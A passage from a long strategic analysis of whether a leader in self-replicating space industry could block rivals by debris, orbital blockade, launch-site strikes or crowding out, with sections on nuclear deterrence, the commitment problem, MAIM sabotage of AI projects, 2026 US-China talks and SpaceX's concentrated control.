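This is less secure than it looks, because it depends on most hits being harmless. By a direct count of the fragments, a rocket crossing the 45,000 tonnes of debris would be hit about 1.5 times, so the figure of 0.005 implies that only one hit in 300 is fatal. Today's satellites may survive hits about that well, but a rocket may be more vulnerable because it has thin tanks full of propellant. With fifty times the mass of debris, a rocket would be hit about 75 times, and if one hit in thirty were fatal, only one rocket in twelve would get through. Moorhouse himself thinks a million tonnes of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst heights, would stop rockets that had no better protection, and his fifty-fold case has more than two million tonnes.

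The model also assumes that the rocket leaves at once, but a Starship carrying heavy cargo to the Moon would have to wait in low orbit for tankers to refuel it. Even in the milder case, a craft of the size Moorhouse assumes would suffer an average of about 0.9 fatal collisions in a day of waiting, and six in a week. Operators could instead refuel at an altitude of around 200 km, where air drag clears most fragments within days. Still, a cascade could make the cheapest route to the Moon much harder to use long before it blocked direct flights.

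### Debris on purpose

Moorhouse also asks how much debris a state would have to put up deliberately to stop launches. He assumes the worst case, that every fragment is of the most damaging kind and every hit is fatal. With ten expected collisions per launch, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through, and with a hundred, no achievable number of launches would be enough.

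He says that a hundred expected collisions would take 58,000 tonnes, but his own formula gives 5.8 × 10⁸ kg, which is 580,000 tonnes. A second error makes the mass too high. He uses the rocket's own speed, 2 km per second, instead of the speed at which the rocket and the debris meet, about 10 km per second, so collisions look five times rarer than they should. With both errors corrected, the mass is about twice what he states.

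| | 10 expected collisions | 100 expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Moorhouse states | 6,000 t | 58,000 t |
| His formula, in the right units | 58,000 t | 580,000 t |
| With the speed corrected too | 12,000 t | 120,000 t |
| Launch cost he gives at today's prices | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| Corrected launch cost at today's prices | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| Launch cost he gives for about 2040 | $180 million | $1.8 billion |
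| Corrected launch cost for about 2040 | $240 million | $2.4 billion |

Moorhouse assumes that launch costs $1,000 per kilogram today and will cost $20 in fifteen years. Correcting only the units would multiply his costs at today's prices by about ten. His claim that a state could probably make launches nearly impossible for less than $1 billion before 2040 still holds for ten expected collisions, but not for a hundred. Even 12,000 tonnes is nearly four times what the world launched in 2025, and Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times larger than his worst case. The state would also have to keep replacing the debris as it fell.

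Shielding could make the task much harder. If a shield stops all but one in p of the fragments that would otherwise be fatal, the model becomes

E[C] = (n / p) × σ × v × T

If debris increased tenfold, a rival could compensate with a shield that lets through a tenth as many of the fragments that hit it, but without better shielding it would need exponentially more launches. The International Space Station uses the usual design, the Whipple shield, which is a thin sheet in front of the main wall. A fragment at orbital speed shatters on the sheet, spreading the impact over a much wider area of the wall.

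The formula Moorhouse uses gives an aluminium wall about 0.8 cm thick to stop a two-gram fragment (he gives 0.66 because he left out one term). Covering the roughly 1,500 square metres of Starship's upper stage would take some 34 tonnes of aluminium, a third of its planned payload, though its steel hull already provides part of this protection. The booster would need no shield because it turns back below the debris. Larger rockets also need less shielding for each tonne they carry. Moorhouse is unsure how well shields would work against debris made to defeat them, but he thinks the escaping rockets would more likely than not get through.

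Moorhouse also doubts that anyone able to carry out the plan would need it. The state would first have to send out machines that could survive and grow on their own, then block others from following by creating debris, which would take a long series of launches from sites that everyone can see. Rivals could attack those sites, unite against the state, or use the remaining time to launch their own craft, which would only have to hinder the leader's machines. A state that could withstand all this would already dominate the Earth. A state with a base on the Moon would be safer from retaliation, but he thinks creating the debris from there would be more complicated.

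A leader that filled an orbit with debris would also lose its own satellites there. Planners call it mutual denial when debris makes an orbit useless to everyone, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025). A leader that sold computing from low orbit or relied on interceptors there would give up much of its power on Earth.

Debris might not stop rivals' nuclear missiles, even though they spend most of their flight at these heights. A warhead exposes only about half a square metre for some 25 minutes. Debris dense enough to hit a rocket a hundred times would hit the warhead only once or twice, and its heat shield might survive that.

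### An armed blockade

Armed satellites could stop a rival's rockets and leave low orbit usable for their owner. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a few lasers in orbit would be enough to destroy any launch the owner had not approved. The essay compares this to the Allied blockade in the Second World War, when agents in foreign ports issued certificates for approved cargoes. Ships without a certificate would be sunk, according to the essay, but in practice the British usually stopped or seized them.

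A few lasers would not be enough. The author gives them a range of about 800 km, and by the absentee formula it would take about 170 to keep one, on average, within range of China's Jiuquan launch site. The evidence that such lasers would work is also thin. The author cites a ground-based laser that shot down 28 small rockets in 2000 and 2001, but those were test targets in New Mexico, a few kilometres from the laser.

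Interceptors are closer to being ready, and enforcing a blockade is much easier for them than stopping a nuclear attack. A rocket going to orbit burns for eight or nine minutes, compared with three to five for a long-range missile, so an interceptor can reach it from farther away. Crews also spend days preparing a large rocket on the pad, which gives the blockader plenty of time to decide whether to act. If the blockader misses during the launch, it can often try again while the spacecraft waits in orbit.

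A blockade differs from missile defense mainly in how many rockets must be stopped at once. CBO's 7,800 interceptors could stop only ten missiles fired together, but a blockader could fire two at every rocket the world launched in 2025 and still have nine-tenths of them left. Two interceptors would also cost less than one Falcon 9 launch, even before AI and robots made them cheaper.

A blockade can also work without stopping every rocket, whereas a single missile that gets through a nuclear shield can destroy a city. If a blockade stopped nine rockets in ten, a rival that needed 550 flights to land a 5,000-tonne seed would have to launch about 5,500. But one successful Starship-sized launch might deliver a very small seed, such as the 7.7-tonne set of machines that Metzger and colleagues designed. The leader would then have to destroy it on the Moon, where it would be fragile for years.

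Blocking only some launches would be harder than shooting everything down. Dolman notes that the US Navy polices the seas partly by boarding and inspecting suspicious ships, but nobody can stop a rocket in flight to look inside. According to a review of his book *Astropolitik* in The Space Review, weapons can pass for scientific satellites, so controlling low orbit would require inspectors at every launch site in the world. A rival that refused to admit inspectors would face a complete blockade.

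A blockaded state could fight back by shooting down the interceptors overhead, launching dozens of rockets together or setting off a nuclear weapon in orbit. A lasting blockade would have to withstand such resistance for years and cover every launch site. Even the U.S. Space Force expects that superiority everywhere and at all times "will likely prove elusive".

A blockade would also alarm a rival with nuclear missiles, because an interceptor that can hit a rocket can often hit a missile. The rival would see the blockade as the start of a missile shield, and it might mistake the destruction of a rocket for the start of a war. A 1974 United Nations resolution counts blockading another state's ports as aggression, and governments would probably see a blockade of launch sites the same way.

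A nuclear power has accepted a blockade before. In October 1962 the United States stopped Soviet ships from taking weapons to Cuba, and the Soviet Union turned its ships back rather than fight. But that blockade lasted less than a month, and President Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. A state facing permanent exclusion from space would have far more to lose by giving in. A leader could probably impose a lasting blockade on a country without nuclear weapons, but it could probably do so to a nuclear power only if the leader already had a reliable missile shield or the rival was unwilling to risk war over its rockets.

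### Attacks on launch sites

Destroying launch sites is simpler and needs no lead in space. The US Space Force lists launch infrastructure, and spacecraft before or just after launch, among the targets for what it calls terrestrial strike. *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* (Cheng, 2018) describes a similar idea among Chinese military writers, the space blockade, which includes attacking launch sites and control centres with missiles, special forces or cyberattacks, shooting down rockets during their climb, and delaying launches so that satellites miss their orbits. Even fishing and pleasure boats below the flight path have delayed several American launches.

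A leader trying to stop others from leaving Earth would have few targets to attack. *How to Win a Space War* (Keil and Oliver, 2026) counts about 40 active launch pads in the world and only 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American. It concludes that the most straightforward way to win a war in space is to stop the enemy from launching. Keil and Oliver both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in defence companies, so they have a stake in the subject, but launch pads are hard to hide and easy to hit.

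The leader would have to keep attacking launch pads for as long as it wanted to keep its rivals on Earth. SpaceX reopened a Florida pad 15 months after a rocket exploded on it in 2016, and a state in a hurry could work faster. Rivals could also launch without fixed pads. In the Second World War, Allied bombers wrecked the concrete bunkers in France from which Germany planned to fire V-2 missiles, and the Germans launched more than 3,000 from mobile units. China's Gravity-1 rocket takes off from a ship and can carry about 6.5 tonnes to low orbit. Five such flights could lift enough to land Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, at their ratio of four kilograms in low orbit for each kilogram landed, if engineers could divide the cargo.

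Rivals could destroy the leader's launch sites in return. If both sides relied on supplies from Earth, neither would gain much. But if the leader's space industry could already make all its own parts, it would keep growing even if every launch pad on Earth were destroyed. If it doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a war that stopped all launches for three years, while rivals would still have nothing in space. A self-sufficient leader would therefore have a reason to start such a war, and its rivals would have a reason to act before it became self-sufficient. But its rivals could still retaliate against its cities, since bombing their launch sites would mean attacking their territory.

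### Exclusion without force

A leader could also crowd out its rivals. Keil and Oliver explain that large satellite constellations in practice keep to separate heights, because two crossing at the same height would constantly risk colliding. An early operator could therefore fill the best orbits, and it could also use up radio frequencies that later operators need.

Filling low orbit with satellites would make it harder for others to run satellites there, but not to fly through it. In Moorhouse's model, if SpaceX's million data-centre satellites were spread through low orbit, a rocket launched without regard to their positions would have about one chance in 80,000 of hitting one. Launch operators can track satellites that large and time their launches to miss them.

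The leader could refuse to launch its rivals' spacecraft, or sell launches so cheaply that nobody else could afford to develop rockets. These tactics would work best against countries without their own rockets. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments built the Ariane rocket partly in response, and by the mid-1980s it had about half the commercial launch market. China, which the United States kept out of the International Space Station, built its own. AI able to design rockets would make it easier for rivals to develop their own space programs.

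International law gives the leader no right to shut others out. According to Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk*, every state was free to use space even before the Outer Space Treaty, because no government objected when Sputnik passed overhead. A leader that wanted to hold others back would do better to propose safety rules that applied to everyone. Moorhouse recommends international payload inspections, modelled on nuclear inspections, to prevent debris attacks, and many governments might welcome them. But if the leader controlled the inspectors, it could extend its lead by delaying rivals' launches for months at a time.

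Governments have accepted unequal rules of this kind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew, and all four built nuclear weapons.

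## What could rivals do before a lead became decisive?

A rival that rejected such rules could still threaten the leader's cities with nuclear weapons. Even if the leader controlled most of the asteroid belt, its voters, ministers and army would live on Earth, where a submarine's missile could reach them in about fifteen minutes.

### Hostages on Earth

The threat of nuclear war kept the United States from dictating to the Soviet Union, whose economy was never half the size of America's. But few would believe a state that threatened nuclear war over one more lunar refinery, so the threat can protect a rival from conquest without stopping the leader's economy from outgrowing the rival's.

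Some people who expect very fast growth in space reply that the leader would gradually have less to lose. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, judged that the United States could deter the Soviet Union if it could absorb an attack and then kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet people and destroy half of Soviet industry. A state with most of its industry beyond the Moon would no longer face the loss of half its industry. After a nuclear exchange it could rebuild its cities with goods from space, while its rival would have nothing left to rebuild with.

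Moving people into space would take much longer than building industry there. If 10,000 rockets a year each carried a hundred people, moving a tenth of the American population off the Earth would take 34 years. In that time, a one-gigawatt industry that doubled every year would grow to use a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. Most of the leading state's people would therefore still be on Earth, where rivals could threaten them, while its lead was growing.

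A ruler could leave Earth much sooner than a large population could, since one flight could carry a whole cabinet. But leaders had deep bunkers throughout the Cold War and still avoided nuclear war, partly because they would have had little left to govern. Mao Zedong said in 1957 that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist, yet even he was careful not to start one. The reply may be right about the distant future, but it does little to weaken the protection that hostages provide in the first twenty or thirty years, unless the side with the lead also builds a reliable shield.

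### Why a rival might prefer to fight early

A rival that can prevent conquest today may doubt that it will be able to in fifteen years. The leader could sincerely promise never to use its future strength, but nothing would hold a later government to the promise. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a peaceful deal to war, but the declining one may still attack because the rising one cannot bind itself to keep the deal.

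Suppose a leading state and its rival divide something worth 100 a year, such as influence over borders and trade, and each looks twenty years ahead. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 a year to the war. Fighting would then be worth 50 − 20 = 30 a year to the rival, or 600 over the twenty years. An equal split that lasted would be worth 1,000, so the rival would gladly accept it.

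But if the leader's growth eventually cuts the rival's chance of winning to one in five, fighting will be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to the rival, and the leader will have no reason to leave it anything.

The leader can still keep the peace by making concessions each year if the change is slow. If the rival's chances fall evenly over ten years, fighting next year will be worth 27 a year for nineteen years, or 513, which is 87 less than fighting now is worth. The leader can therefore keep the peace by letting the rival have 87 of this year's 100. If the change takes five years, the rival loses 144 by waiting a year, which is more than the leader can give. The political scientist Robert Powell made the general point in 2006 that war becomes likely when power shifts faster than the stronger side can compensate the weaker.

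The table applies this to a space industry that has to grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before it changes the balance on Earth.

| Industry doubles every | Time until the balance has changed | Price of peace in the first year, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 59 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 87 |
| 6 months | 5 years | 144 |
| 1 month | 10 months | 600 |

In this example, a peaceful bargain is possible only if the change takes longer than about eight years. Real growth would make a bargain harder, because half of the final industry appears in the last doubling. Negotiation also takes time. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, and if space industry doubled every month, the balance would change long before such talks finished.

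The result also depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each side lost 50 a year instead of 20, fighting would be worth nothing to the rival even today, and it would not attack. Nuclear weapons would make the losses far greater, which is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear power would start an all-out war over a lunar base. But a rival might expect to lose much less by attacking machines without killing anyone, and it could be tempted if it expected the leader to respond in kind and go no further.

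### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Just after the war, the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, though its share of total world output was lower, about 27% in 1950 by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. Its leaders knew the atomic monopoly would end. In Fearon's terms, the United States was therefore the power facing decline, and several prominent people wanted it to act first.

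In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb programme, wrote that a realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Bertrand Russell suggested several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for preventive war increased after the first Soviet atomic test. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman's advisers considered preventive war that year and rejected it.

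The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to dominance, partly because it was weaker than it looked. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten America's allies in return.

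The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked atomic attack abhorrent. The Soviet Union acted as though it knew this when it blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans and British responded by flying in food and coal.

The American nuclear monopoly was also short. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

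The American atomic monopoly suggests that a temporary lead in a terrible weapon, even with half the world's factories behind it, can fall well short of decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence about a state with 99% of world output and thousands of ways to strike, which might be able to do what the Harmon committee thought impossible. It is also weak evidence that a leader would show restraint, because the United States held back from a war that its own officers thought would be long and difficult. A state with a short lead in space could be tempted to attack before the lead ended, as Truman's advisers were, but with much better odds of winning.

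### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a threat short of war. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance. Each side would expect this, so neither would rush ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

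The sabotage would escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil an AI's training, to open attacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI project could not easily shield itself, because it needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, and rivals could strike while it was still digging bunkers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make the steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. Their model for inspections is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory.

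Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does, because progress in AI happens inside computers and is harder to see than a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that deterrence fails if rivals cannot tell how far a project has got. They might strike too late, or attack a project that was no danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent AI smarter than people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect confrontations that could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules.

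*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of ballistic missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make the threats stable. Their argument is persuasive about motives, but it does not show that rivals could see enough to act at the right moment.

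### Would sabotage work against industry in space?

Rivals could see much more of a space industry. Missile-warning satellites would detect all of the roughly 550 launches needed to land the opening scenario's 5,000 tonnes. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the Moon at half a metre per pixel, which is sharp enough to show new pits, roads and buildings. Other states could send similar orbiters.

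Rivals could estimate how close the base was to self-sufficiency by comparing its growth with its deliveries from Earth. A base that doubled in size while deliveries stayed flat would be making more of its own parts. This would give rivals a measurable warning sign, which critics say MAIM lacks. This sign would be less reliable in the asteroid belt, where distances are greater and the owner could scatter its machines.

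The early steps of sabotage would also carry over well to a Moon base, since a rival could attack a young base's supplies from Earth without sending anything to the Moon. Physical attacks on the base would be slower, but they would probably kill nobody, so a threat to make them would be easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre near a town. If a rival destroyed the base three years after landing, the leader would lose three years of growth and need another 550 launches to replace it.

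Once the industry was self-sufficient, rivals could only threaten the leader's territory, the same unstable position that *Against racing to AGI* describes. A rival that understood this would have to act while the base was small and nobody knew whether it would succeed, so the rival might wreck a harmless science station. The leader, in turn, would have a reason to rush through the vulnerable period or hide how close it was to self-sufficiency.

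If each side could wreck the other's young base through sabotage, perhaps neither would get a self-replicating industry started. That would suit a state that was behind, but everyone could be worse off if the industry would have been peaceful.

### The Soviet response to Star Wars

The Soviet Union faced a similar decision when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983. Its leader, Yuri Andropov, called the programme a bid to disarm his country. If the shield had worked, the Soviet missile force would have lost much of its value. Soviet leaders had years of warning and thousands of nuclear weapons, but they did not attack.

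The Soviet Union prepared countermeasures to the planned American missile shield. In 1985 it approved a large programme of work on missile defence, space weapons and ways of getting through the shield. In May 1987 it launched a mock-up of an orbital laser station weighing about 80 tonnes. The mock-up turned the wrong way after separating from its rocket and fell into the Pacific.

The Soviet Union also tried to bargain. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its research on space defences in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the deal collapsed, although the defences had not been built. Four months later Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to the American programme, and the two men signed it in December 1987. By then Soviet scientists had argued that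 missiles could overcome the defences cheaply. The physicist Andrei Sakharov called the planned system a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that German forces went round in 1940.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, studied the papers of a Soviet defence official and concluded in 2017 that Star Wars, the US missile defence programme often credited with bankrupting the Soviet Union, had mostly complicated arms control. The programme also gave the Soviet arms industry an argument for more projects.

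The Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative gives some hope that a rival would not start a preventive war. The Soviet Union feared for its nuclear deterrent, but chose to negotiate and build weapons rather than attack. However, the missile shield was decades away at best, and Soviet leaders came to believe that they could defeat it. A rival with two years of warning and no countermeasure would have much less reason to wait.

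### Bargains that could hold

The simplest answer to the commitment problem is for the leader to hand over something now that it cannot easily take back, such as a share of its machines, rather than promise to share the solar system in thirty years. If the leader gave its rivals a quarter of its lunar industry, and industry doubled every year, the leader would regain its former size in five months. The rivals' industry would stay a third as large as the leader's for as long as both grew at the same rate. The leader would therefore lose little wealth, though its lead would shrink. The rivals would still have to check the machines' software for hidden controls, and the leader might refuse if it wanted dominance more than safety.

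Rivals could also make a lunar industry a shared project from the start, with each state supplying essential parts. On the International Space Station, the American segment supplies most of the power and the Russian segment keeps the station in orbit. The partners kept working together after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly because neither side could easily run the station alone. In a lunar industry, this mutual dependence would end once the machines could make all the parts themselves. The partners would then have to rely on joint ownership and on having engineers from every state at the control centres.

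Governments have also inspected rocket factories before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent thirteen years outside a plant in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had made a banned missile and still made the Topol. They could X-ray containers leaving the plant to check that they held the permitted missile, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Inspectors at launch sites could similarly look for weapons and count the machines going to the Moon. But a satellite built on the Moon never passes through a launch site on Earth, so inspectors would need access to the lunar factories before they began making spacecraft.

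Agreements can fail when each side wants the other to go first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Agreements can also expire or lose members. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences let either side leave on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed a year later. A treaty limiting a fast-growing space industry would need penalties that still hurt the leader once it no longer needed imports.

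Rivals that failed to get a deal could form a coalition and cut off the leader's supplies. This could work while the industry was young, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Japanese chemicals. But if chips make up as little of the industry's mass as estimated earlier, one Starship could carry enough for a million tonnes of machinery, so a leader that expected an embargo could stockpile them. It could also divide the coalition by offering cheap power or a share of the industry to any member that left.

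An embargo also encourages its target to make the restricted goods itself. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted foreign remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and that China objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that four days later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the less advanced Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was building its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

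### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI and nuclear risk but have announced no agreement on weapons or industry in space. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

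It is unclear what the United States and China would have to report through their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and that both governments would first need rules making their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

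In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control, which may leave a little more room for negotiation. But China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has little reason to accept equal limits. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

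Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The promise appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would be hard to reconcile with interceptors in orbit, which may have less than 30 seconds to respond to a launch. Applying the promise to missile defence would rule out the fastest systems, but exempting missile defence would leave out one of the weapons most likely to alarm a rival.

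Military contacts have grown as well. Officials met in early November to discuss crisis communications and later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, but an agreement on preventing accidents remained unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia and the Pacific. Chinese officials may doubt the first claim while Washington tightens its chip controls, a mild form of the commitment problem.

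China and Russia have for years proposed a treaty banning weapons in orbit and the use of force against objects in space. The United States rejects it because it would not adequately address ground-based anti-satellite missiles and because nobody could effectively check compliance, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*. Both objections are reasonable, since China could sign and keep its ground-based missiles, but the United States has offered only voluntary measures in return. When reporters asked Trump about the Chinese test on 1 December, he said "we test weapons in space" too, as ETV Bharat reports. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

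## Could a company rather than a state hold such a lead?

Governments can bargain with one another over weapons in orbit, but SpaceX, a single company controlled by one man, launches most of the world's payload. A company could in principle build a lead in space that its own government then failed to control.

Tom Davidson asks, at the end of his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, whether one company could come to produce more than half of world output. His answer is about industry in general, but a company trying to dominate from space would face most of the same obstacles.

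### Nine doublings in nine months

In Davidson's scenario, a company gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI by automating its own AI research before anyone else. It protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, winning favourable regulation, or sabotaging competitors with cyberattacks. It also tries to make its government so reliant on its services that breaking it up would hurt the economy. By then, AI would do far more of the world's mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all of it.

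Output also depends on machines and buildings, and the company would need more than the $400 trillion or so that the rest of the world has. Spending $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would not get the company anywhere near that. It would have to own machines that built more machines, and it would have to outgrow everyone before a competitor caught up in AI. Davidson generously gives it $1 trillion of capital and nine more months. If the capital doubled every month, the company would end up with

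$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson called this plausible but unlikely. He would bet against monthly doubling, because he expects physical capital to double only about once a year at first. At that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion in those nine months, and the company would still be behind even with monthly doubling.

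He later came to see the scenario as more plausible. He now thinks that by the time a company had this monopoly, its AI would probably have improved its own software far beyond human ability, and that such AI might design machines that copy themselves much faster. He did not say how likely he now considers the scenario.

In the online discussion of the essay, a critic argued that a company could pay for the build-up through ordinary trade. It would sell drugs, films, software and advice, and spend the income on raw materials, labour and better robots. It would keep its best AI and machines and sell only the second best. Its customers would have plenty of money but could not use it to reach space unless the company chose to sell them the means.

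Davidson answered that the company would need help from existing firms, which would want a large share of the profits. His main example was ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead. The critic thought the leader's AI could steal ASML's data, buy the firm or win over its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its most valuable knowledge offline and in its engineers' heads, and that rebuilding its machines from its suppliers' parts would take many months. But he conceded that ASML could not realistically wait if the leader sabotaged every competitor for years, which he called probably the critic's strongest argument.

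A company has one advantage over a country. It can decide not to sell technology that rivals might copy, while a government would have to stop its own firms from selling it.

### SpaceX in 2026

SpaceX is the nearest thing to such a company today. It put 2,213 tonnes into orbit on 170 flights in 2025, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At that rate, one week of launches would be enough to deliver the first set of lunar machines that Metzger and colleagues designed. SpaceX is limited less by its rockets than by its lack of those machines and a working lander.

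In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models and already owned the social network X. SpaceX's combined accounts for 2025 show which parts make money:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink and other connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Launch and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| AI and X | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion |

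SpaceX is not yet an economic giant. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue. SpaceX invested $20.7 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, and at that rate it would take 48 years to spend Davidson's $1 trillion. It has begun to finance its growth roughly as the critic described, since the AI company Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing. But Anthropic competes with it in AI, and a company trying to build a monopoly would not rent chips to a competitor.

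SpaceX is much more unusual in how few people control it. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before its share offering, and SpaceWar expected him to keep more than half afterwards. He can earn a billion shares if the company meets targets for its market value and founds a Mars colony of at least a million people. He can earn another 302 million if it meets similar market-value targets and its data centres beyond the Earth deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, about five times the power people now use from all sources.

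The American government depends heavily on SpaceX. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security launches in 2025, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. SpaceX also sells Starshield, a version of Starlink for government customers that can track targets, gather intelligence and detect missile launches. About a fifth of its revenue, $3.7 billion, came from federal agencies.

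The Pentagon has more choice when it buys weapons. On 30 November 2026 Bloomberg News reported that defence officials had cut SpaceX and two other companies from the group developing software to control Golden Dome's interceptor satellites, having judged that they did too poorly at the programme's first milestone (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX is still competing to build the interceptor hardware, and still works on two military satellite networks and other Golden Dome software. According to The Insider, the winners could later receive production contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. With a dozen firms in the competition, officials could drop SpaceX from one part of it without much trouble, which they could not do with launches.

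### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that a space company can limit the operations of an army that relies on it. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and said a year later that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions had barred service there, and that he would have turned it on if the president had ordered him to.

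Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further in late September 2022, ordering engineers to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region as Ukrainian troops advanced. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and a Ukrainian military official told the agency that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured the area about six weeks later, so if the report is right, the cut delayed the advance but did not stop it.

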